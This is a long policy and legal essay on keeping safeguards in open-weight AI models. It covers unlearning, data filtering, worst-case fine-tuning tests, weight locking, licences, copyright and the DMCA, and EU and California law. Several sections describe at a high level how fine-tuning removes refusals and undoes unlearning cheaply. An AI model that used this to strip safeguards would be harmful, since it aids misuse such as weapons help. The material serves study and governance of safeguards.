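Circuit breaking, one leading method, trains the model on two collections of text, one harmless and one dangerous. The training preserves the model's internal activity on the harmless text and scrambles it on the dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit breaking with the paper's own method. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge about biological threats at least as well on multiple-choice questions, with little effect on general ability.

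However, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further, even on text unrelated to biological threats. The model can hardly have learned about the subject from that text, so it probably had the knowledge all along. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study's explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability intact. Removing the wrapper takes much less training than teaching the model the subject would.

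Other unlearning methods have had the same problem. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that as few as ten training examples have undone leading methods, and that unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave models false information about biological threats, hoping it would displace the truth or at least make it harder to learn. At most, this slightly slowed the models' learning of the real material, and it often raised their scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

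### Leaving the material out

The main method in *Deep Ignorance* was to keep knowledge of potentially dangerous biology out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on the subject from the text used in the first stage of training, and trained models on the rest.

They began with a list of terms that often appear in such documents. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the collection. A less strict version used a small AI model to check whether some of the flagged documents were really about the dangerous subject. This kept some harmless biology documents that the strictest filter discarded. Running that model took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. But the developer has to filter before training, and may have to start again if it finds a gap in the filter afterwards.

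The finished models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general ability, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material using about 300 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for all 10,000 training steps in the experiment, more than ten times as long as the other defences in the study lasted. Training on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not bring out the knowledge, because the filtered models had little of it.

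Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a similar result with a finer filter and a different subject. They removed individual words and phrases about medicine and kept the rest of each document. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to learn much about weapons. On medical text, the largest filtered model only matched an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, reducing the equivalent compute only to about one-thirtieth. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. It was also ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

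Rathi and Radford's filter had a greater effect on larger models. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at learning a forbidden subject from the little material the filter missed. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, so they could not show that the trend continues in models large enough to be dangerous.

The evidence for filtering is less independent than it might seem. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that protect refusals, so filtered models have not undergone the same tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports a tenfold advantage for filtering, but that figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and Casper led that study and are also the first two names on the paper on open problems. Rathi and Radford provide the best independent support, but they tested filtering on their own models, not the *Deep Ignorance*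 ones.

The ten thousand steps took O'Brien and colleagues only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They think finding the right text would be harder, since a filtered model has to learn the subject rather than recover it. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and those were only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Someone who wanted the real knowledge would need material that is harder to find and the expertise to judge it. As with removing refusals, though, only one group would have to do the work and share the result.

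### What filtering can't prevent

Filtering training data resembles publishers' most effective tactic against ad blocking, which was to keep content on the server. But a publisher can still send an article to anyone who agrees to its terms, while filtering withholds the removed knowledge from every user of the weights, including those with good reasons to want it.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge from another source, just as the reader shut out by Forbes found the same news on ten other sites. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. An AI system that can search the web might find such passages by itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied passages, but only until someone fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences in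 the study withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it without the model. But a person or model that finds a document may not understand it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that a model trained on a subject may likewise make better use of what it finds. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

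Filtering also does little about harms that require no special knowledge, such as threats or abuse. Studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than ordinary models, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A filtered model can therefore still lose its refusals, and it would then be willing to help with a weapon but have little of the knowledge needed to do so.

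Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Someone defending a computer network needs to understand how people attack one, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a filtered model was a tenth as likely as an unfiltered one to answer people's common health questions correctly. The experiment was designed to remove medical knowledge, but a real developer would not want to release a model without it.

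One possible compromise is to train a model so that a particular ability sits in a separate module, then leave that module out of the public release. The developer could keep the module on its own servers for trusted customers. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't count on its safeguards can assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model for harm and used the results in deciding whether to publish the weights.

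They imagined an attacker with experts, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems, giving it tools such as a web browser.

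OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the capability level OpenAI calls High. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even a version modified to simulate such an attack did not reach that level. The modified version did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the High level, on nearly all of the company's biology tests. The two scored about the same in outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

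Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss would give people much more help with biology than the open models they could already download. On most tests, at least one existing model scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. The version given hostile training generally scored highest of the open models, but by small margins. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

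The results give very little evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that OpenAI used some of the new protective techniques in gpt-oss, and that hostile versions did not reach the High level. They fell short mainly because gpt-oss wasn't capable enough. The refusals disappeared, and OpenAI's data filtering had no obvious effect. The company had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving a collection still leaves a great deal to learn from, which may explain why OpenAI saw so little benefit from filtering when O'Brien and colleagues saw so much.

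A developer has good reason to hold back a model that fails this kind of test, but a pass is less reassuring. The weights stay in circulation while training methods and search tools improve, so an attacker in two years may get more out of the same weights than OpenAI's staff could in 2025. The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass with each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

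Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Concordia AI and Z.AI say in their framework that developers should treat such tests as necessary. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered it through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Concordia AI and Z.AI present this as a good example of a staged release, but don't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model for harm during the process.

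### Locking the weights

The remaining option is to publish the weights in a form that people can't use freely. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe proposals to encrypt a model so that a chip can run or alter it only after an authorised decryption step. A related idea is hardware locking, in which secure chips certify that they may run a particular model. Hardware locking resembles Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned plan for devices to certify their software, except that the check would protect the weights.

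If such a lock worked, the owner of the computer could not fine-tune the model without permission, so its refusals and any attached filter would stay in place. The developer might also be able to withhold permission from a customer who misused the model. The lock would not stop people from getting a harmful answer with a cleverly worded request, which also happens with models that run on a developer's own servers. It would also have to hold on every computer, because if one person extracted the unencrypted weights, everyone else could copy them.

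A second form of encryption, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it, so the user's machine would never hold readable weights. A developer could publish an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted. Users would then have to send every request through the developer, which could refuse some. But the calculations are extremely slow. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

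An easier approach is to run some of a model's layers on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's servers. The two parts must constantly exchange data as the model generates a reply, which slows it down. Users might also be able to reconstruct the developer's part by studying how it responds, which has proved fairly easy when that part is small.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that none of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. With a split model or homomorphic encryption, users would need the developer's servers for every reply, so they couldn't work offline. Hardware locking might let them keep their data on their own machines, but they would need approved chips, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Researchers would need the developer's permission to examine or adapt the model.

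Casper and colleagues therefore discuss these methods as possible stages before an open release, so that a developer can see how people use a model while it is still possible to withdraw it.

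## Can a licence stop users from removing safeguards?

A developer that can't make a safeguard hard to remove can still forbid people to remove it, usually in the model's licence, which sets out what people may do with the weights. Several companies have tried this, but on 2 April 2026 NVIDIA published a new licence without its earlier ban, and Google released its latest open models under a licence that doesn't restrict how people use them. The remaining bans may be hard to enforce, because it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights.

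### What the licences forbid

NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025 let people use, alter and sell the company's AI models without paying NVIDIA. But a user's rights ended automatically if they disabled, bypassed or weakened a "safety guardrail" in the model without substituting a "substantially similar" one "appropriate for your use case". A hospital could probably have replaced NVIDIA's safeguard with one that allowed franker medical answers, but someone who removed the refusals without replacing them would have lost the right to use the model. The licence didn't specify who would judge whether a replacement was good enough.

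NVIDIA's (2026) Open Model Agreement, released in April, has no such clause and gives no reason for leaving it out. It is irrevocable, and ends only if the user sues somebody over the model or its output for patent or copyright infringement. NVIDIA also gave up its right to change the terms to meet new legal requirements. Under the old licence, users had to accept such changes or stop using the model. The new agreement covers only works released with a notice that refers to it, so the old terms presumably still apply to models that NVIDIA hasn't re-released.

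Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Gemma models released before Gemma 4. The terms forbid the uses listed in a separate policy, and anyone who passes a model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It might be able to do this by asking a hosting company to cut off a customer who runs the model on its servers. But the terms give Google no way to reach a copy on an offline laptop.

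Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google says that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and that they can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", but it doesn't mention safeguards. By then people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, so Google had a commercial reason to choose a licence that developers already understood.

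Apache 2.0 leaves little room for a ban on removing safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the licence grants broad, unconditional rights to use and change a work, doesn't require users to accept anything, and lists all the conditions for passing the work on. It will often override a use policy published alongside it. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so it has already permitted users to remove the model's refusals.

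Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, are much stricter. Henderson and Lemley report that the terms forbid any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Unlike NVIDIA's old clause, they don't let users substitute a safeguard of their own.

Permissive licences are more common than restrictive ones. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, while 21.2 per cent had a use policy. The permissive group includes ten models under NVIDIA's open licence, though, which still had the guardrail clause at the time. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Most use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the models' Hugging Face pages don't mention it.

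Many use policies mainly restrict how people use a model rather than how they modify it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found 127 different restrictions in 30 developers' policies, most commonly on disinformation and harassment. A novelist who removed a model's refusals so that it would write violent crime fiction might break Llama's ban on removing safeguards without breaking a policy against harassment.

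### Does anyone own the weights?

Software licences usually get their force from copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes copyright, and a licence gives permission on conditions. If a user breaks a condition closely tied to the owner's rights, the permission no longer covers them, and further copying may infringe. The owner can also sue a stranger who got the program from somebody else. An American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that open-source licences can work this way.

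None of this helps a developer if the weights have no copyright, and Henderson and Lemley argue that they probably don't. US copyright protects the work of human authors. The Copyright Office compared the prompts people use to make AI pictures to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user describes the picture but doesn't control how the machine carries out the description. Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way, because a developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights.

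They also object that weights are functional. US copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, however someone writes them down, and weights are largely a procedure for turning an input into an output.

A developer could reply that ordinary programs also reach users as long strings of numbers that hardly anyone can read, and that American courts have protected those by copyright since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces the numbers from text a programmer wrote, so they carry the programmer's expression, while weights have no such text behind them. This is a good answer for the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast collection of other people's writing. It seems a little weaker for the later stages, since a developer may commission thousands of example replies and choose carefully among them. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge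 that developers have some control over how a model behaves, but consider it too indirect to make anyone the author of the weights.

They also consider some less direct claims to ownership. A developer might claim copyright in its selection of training data, but taking whatever is available on the internet isn't a very creative selection. It could also argue that the model contains memorised copies of works the developer owns, but that would be awkward for companies now defending themselves against authors and publishers who say the same about their own works. The software that runs a model probably does have copyright, but users can run the same weights with other software.

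All this is a prediction about how courts would rule. Chae and colleagues agree that weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, but note that no settled precedent exists.

### Relying on a contract

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which requires an agreement. Developers can get one easily enough on an official download page. Meta makes people accept its terms before they can download Llama, and American courts are fairly lenient about what counts as acceptance online.

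Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and those who download such a copy may never have agreed to any terms. As they put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Google wrote its Gemma terms to cover a copy "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and to treat using the model as acceptance. But a court is unlikely to hold people to terms they had no reasonable chance of seeing.

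A licence has a serious weakness when one person removes a model's refusals and thousands of others download the result. The person who removed them may be the only one who accepted the developer's terms, and may have uploaded the altered model under a false name.

Contract law is state law, so federal copyright law could also override a contract claim, as it might override the newspapers' advertising claim against Brave. This rule, known as preemption, can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress had left free for everyone to use.

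Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright and so can be enforced, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit was less willing to enforce contract terms in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode its claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts. He objected that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create "its own private copyright system".

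Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under this rule. They think bans on harmful uses have a better chance because they are meant to protect people rather than to control copying. A ban on removing safeguards resembles both, since it is meant to prevent harm but does so by forbidding people to alter a work, and the right to make altered versions normally belongs to a copyright owner. NVIDIA's old clause might have survived more easily than Meta's because it let people change a safeguard if they put in a suitable replacement.

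The court's location could therefore matter a good deal. The NVIDIA and Gemma terms both send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. Federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit, and Henderson and Lemley regard its position on preemption as uncertain.

Even a developer that won a lawsuit over its licence might not gain much. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and a company that gives its model away would struggle to show how much money it lost when somebody removed the refusals. A court order to delete the altered model would be more useful, but other people might already have copied the model by then.

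### Enforcement and deterrence

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. Since then, no developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's safeguards. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent, but that was to enforce the law rather than a developer's licence.

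Meta came closest to enforcing its rights in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. Admiral had more success with its notice about EasyList, but Admiral wanted only one line removed.

Developers also have reasons to avoid testing their licences in court. Many train their models on material collected from websites, sometimes in breach of the sites' terms. If a developer persuaded a court that its licence terms were binding, websites could use the ruling to enforce their own terms against it. If it lost, the ruling would publicly show that its licence was weak.

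A licence can influence people without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley accept that businesses may obey doubtful terms to avoid long and expensive litigation, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls licensing the "threshold issue" and advises companies to check whether a licence permits fine-tuning and to look into the history of any model that someone else has modified. A company that follows this advice probably won't build a product on a copy of Llama with its refusals removed, whatever a court might decide about the licence.

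Chae and colleagues respond similarly to doubts about enforcement. They suggest that people should have to acknowledge the safety information on download pages, that users should be able to report violations, and that hosts should remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. A licence could help hosts do this, because they can remove a model for breaking its licence without deciding how dangerous it is. If the model was released under Apache 2.0, the host would need another reason to remove it.

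These benefits mostly affect people who were already fairly careful. A company with a legal department, such as a bank, is unlikely to want help with a weapon, and someone who does want it has little reason to worry about breaching a contract. The licence terms can also discourage useful work. Hossain and colleagues had to defeat models' safeguards to find out how well they held up, and Henderson and Lemley point out that Llama 3.2's terms do not protect good-faith research. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can keep researchers out.

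### Applying the ad-blocking rulings to altered models

No court seems to have applied the German and EU rulings on ad blockers and game software to an AI model, so applying them here means extending their reasoning to facts the judges never considered. The rulings suggest asking whether the user has altered protected code and whether the licence already allows it. The answers depend on how the user removes the safeguard.

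If a user fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing and saves the result, the saved file differs from the one the developer published. The user therefore can't rely on eyeo's main defence in Hamburg. The US ruling in favour of the Game Genie wouldn't help much either, because the saved file is permanent.

The user could still argue that the weights fail the *Sony v Datel* test for protected code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so they are enough to reproduce it. But they may not count as the developer's own intellectual creation because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, a training process set the numbers. It is harder to judge whether the weights are instructions for a computer. They determine what the computer calculates, but a separate program has to read them and do the calculations, so a court might treat them as data rather than instructions.

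If copyright protected the weights, a person who uploaded an altered copy would be in a weaker legal position than eyeo. Eyeo supplied a tool that readers used on Springer's pages, but the uploader would be distributing a version of the developer's work, and so couldn't put the whole responsibility on the people who download it.

Apache 2.0 lets users alter a model and upload the altered version. NVIDIA's licence of October 2025 generally allowed altered versions too, but it withdrew that permission from anyone who removed a guardrail without replacing it. Any copy that person made afterwards could infringe NVIDIA's copyright in the weights, if it had any. Without copyright in the weights, NVIDIA could not use copyright law to stop the copying.

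The user has a better argument if the saved weights stay the same and a second program changes the model's behaviour only while the model is running. To produce a reply, the computer calculates a long series of temporary numbers from the weights and the user's request. A program that changes those numbers does much the same as Datel's software did to Sony's game. Under *Sony v Datel*, the temporary numbers probably fall outside the EU's protection for software because nobody could recreate the model from them.

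But the computer also has to load the weights into memory. If the second program changes the copy in memory, Springer's argument about bytecode in the browser's memory seems to fit more closely, and the German courts have yet to settle that argument. The legal result could therefore depend on which numbers the program changed, though the user might not know or care.

A contract could prohibit users who accept it from bypassing safeguards, even if they don't alter any protected code. NVIDIA's old clause applied to anyone who bypassed a guardrail or made it less effective, whether or not they changed the weights. Apache 2.0 has no equivalent restriction.

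Switching off a separate filter alters the model least, because the user just runs the weights without it. The user could still be altering the developer's script if it starts the filter and they delete the line that does so. The script is more likely than the weights to be protected by copyright, because a person wrote it. But the user can usually avoid the problem by running the model with another program, and if the script is under Apache 2.0, they are free to edit it.

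NVIDIA's old licence might have covered this too. It applied to guardrails "contained in the Model", and it defined the model broadly enough to include the software and configuration files that came with it. A filter in the same package would probably have counted, but one that users had to download separately might not have.

### Could a refusal count as a technical lock?

Anti-circumvention law could protect developers more broadly than a contract, because it applies to people who never agreed to a licence and to those who supply tools for removing safeguards. Under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, however, the safeguard would have to "effectively control access" to a copyrighted work.

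In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a temporary exemption from the DMCA for people who bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias. Jonathan Weiss had requested it as part of a review the office holds every three years. The exemption would also have let researchers share their findings and techniques, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The proposal grew to include other research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* gives the examples of outputs that are sexually explicit or infringe copyright. The version the office assessed covered only AI services that run on a provider's servers.

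In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights concluded that none of three safeguards effectively controls access: separate filters, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and training that teaches a model to refuse. Unlike a password, these safeguards let anyone use the chatbot, and it will answer an almost unlimited variety of requests. She also doubted that a cleverly worded request "circumvents" anything, since the system processes it like any other.

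The Register discussed fine-tuning more briefly. She wrote that a section 1201 claim would face several challenges, and that safety training is unlikely to count as an effective control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

The Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption, largely because she thought the law probably didn't forbid the researchers' work. She worried that granting an exemption would imply that the law did forbid such work by anyone the exemption didn't cover. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies that run AI services, which can close a researcher's account. Those companies can't cut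 off someone who has downloaded the weights in this way.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, partly disagreed. It argued that a researcher would be circumventing a control by tricking a model into revealing instructions it had been trained to keep secret. This is a stronger case of circumvention than most refusals are, because the instructions are an existing text that the provider is keeping from the user. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the answer usually doesn't exist until the model writes it.

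The Register's opinion doesn't settle the matter for open weights, since she was considering hosted services and a court could disagree with her. But a developer would probably have an even weaker case after publishing the weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that nobody needs to get past an access control to reach a file that the developer shares openly. The Sixth Circuit used similar reasoning about Lexmark's printers. Henderson and Lemley also reject a claim under the main US computer-hacking law, because the user already has access to the entire model.

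They also consider whether a developer could claim that a model's trained refusals to recite copyrighted books are a lock protecting those books. The developer would then have to say that the model stores the books, which is what authors have been trying to prove in their lawsuits against AI companies.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began its next review of exemptions to section 1201 in June and issued a notice of proposed rules on 28 October. Even a new exemption for AI research would protect people only from liability under that section. It wouldn't make a model's refusals count as digital locks, or release anyone from a licence they had accepted.

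Encryption is much closer to the kind of lock that section 1201 describes. But the law protects locks on copyrighted works, so a developer that encrypted its weights would still have to show that it had copyright in them, or in something else behind the same lock.

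## Can legislators keep safeguards in place, and whom can they reach?

A statute can bind people who never accepted a licence, and it can apply whether or not anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights. But authorities can enforce it only against someone they can find, such as the original developer, someone who modifies the model, a host that distributes it, a company that sells access to it, or a user. Neither the European Union nor the US federal government appears to have made it unlawful simply to remove a model's refusals. California has come closest, with a law about a different safeguard, the hidden label that marks a picture as AI-generated.

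### Duties on the original developer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, even if the developer publishes the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. No open-weight developer has yet shown that its model's refusals can withstand such attacks. The duty to reduce risks may lead developers to test the worst case, filter the training text, or keep the weights to themselves.

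Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, they are exempt from most of the documentation but not from the other two duties. None of these duties requires them to train a model to refuse anything, so someone who removes the refusals from one of these models is removing a feature that the Act never required.

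The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The administration introduced the framework in August. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the biggest American developers would hand over new models for a safety check, but that all open-source models are exempt, which presumably includes open-weight models. The details are hard to confirm, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, since a check before release matters most when nobody can reverse the release.

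Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic could comply because it had never published their weights.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor a modified version caused catastrophic harm. Developers would have stayed responsible for a modified version unless someone had spent heavily on fine-tuning it. Opponents argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing weights, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Developers are easier to find than the people who later modify, share or use their models, but they can't control what those people do, so they can only be sure of avoiding such liability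 if they don't release the weights.

### California's rule on removing a label

The California AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942, takes a narrower approach. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act* reproduces the original law and AB 853, a 2025 amendment that postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires the maker of a generative AI system to put a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio the system produces, but not in text. This hidden data identifies the maker, the system and the time of creation. The maker must also offer a free tool that reads it.

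The original law also required a provider that licensed its system to make the licensee agree, by contract, to keep the system's labelling function. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* shows that these rules were still current on 7 September 2026.

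They lasted less than two months. On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it replaced revocation with notice, repair and reporting. Under the new text, published by CalMatters (2026), a provider must tell licensees their legal obligations when granting the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send them a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system, or to stop using and distributing it, including any copies, and must report which they did. If they don't report, or report that they did neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

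The new process suits open weights better than the old one did. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 has no right to revoke the licence because somebody removed a label, so the old duty to revoke would have conflicted with the licence. The developer can now send a notice instead. The licensee's duty to respond comes from state law, so the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone owns the weights.

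The penalties for licensees may also have become tougher. The earlier text allowed only a court order and legal fees against a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. SB 1000 dropped that provision, so licensees now seem to face the general penalty of $5,000 per violation. The law counts each day as a separate violation for providers but not for licensees.

The process begins only when a provider knows about a change and can identify the person who made it. Under SB 1000, providers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. The process could work against a company that builds a well-known image app on a well-known model. It would do little about someone who alters a model on a home computer or uploads it under a false name, since the provider won't know whom to notify.

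SB 1000 may reach some of these people in another way, by dropping the original law's requirement that a system have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Someone who publishes an altered image model could therefore count as a provider and have to add labels, although a court might decide that altering a model isn't the same as producing one.

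The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but providers have to include it only where technically feasible. That condition may greatly weaken the requirement for open-weight models. Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that people can run an open-weight image model without any labelling software, and that fine-tuning can remove labelling built into the weights. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, includes a similar concern from the bill's sponsor, who said that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attacks, or even ordinary changes such as file compression.

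So even the closest legal counterpart to a ban on removing safeguards has the same weakness as trained refusals. It also protects something simpler, since a regulator can check whether a picture has a label but would find it much harder to define which requests a model must refuse, and how often.

### When does a modifier become a provider in the EU?

In the EU, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties, but only if the modification is significant. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the change and summarising any new training data, cover only the modification.

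Removing refusals takes far less computing than the threshold. For a given model, the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to use about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million, less than a ten-thousandth of those 5 trillion, when they tried to teach filtered models the missing biology. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing.

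A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because some ways of removing refusals would still fall below it. It would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to its notes, or a university that adapts one to a minority language. Computing power is a poor measure of what a modifier has removed from a model, though it is a reasonable measure of how much they have added. California's rule instead depends on whether a particular function still works, which seems a better test for a safeguard, but someone must first define the function.

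Gomes also points out that the problem isn't confined to open-weight models. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI controlled the servers the model ran on, so a regulator could have ordered it to check customers' training data or test the fine-tuned models.

### Hosts and extension stores

A host is easier to find than the people who upload to it, and one decision by a host affects everyone who uses the site. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid hosts to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the labels the Transparency Act requires. The rule, which SB 1000 left in place, covers websites and apps that offer model weights or source code for download.

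An earlier version of AB 853 would also have prohibited hosts from offering "tools designed to remove disclosures", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025), but the enacted law does not. From January, a host could therefore break the law by distributing an image model without the labelling function, but not by distributing a separate program that strips labels from finished pictures. This part of the law does not cover the program's maker either. Several industry associations opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

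Much will depend on what counts as knowing. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, too many for anyone to inspect by hand. A host would have trouble denying knowledge if an uploader advertised that a model no longer adds labels, or the original developer complained. It is less clear what a host should do with an ordinary image model whose developer put the labeling function in a separate program, so that the weights alone never added labels. A cautious host might take down many such models, while another might argue that the developer's package as a whole complies.

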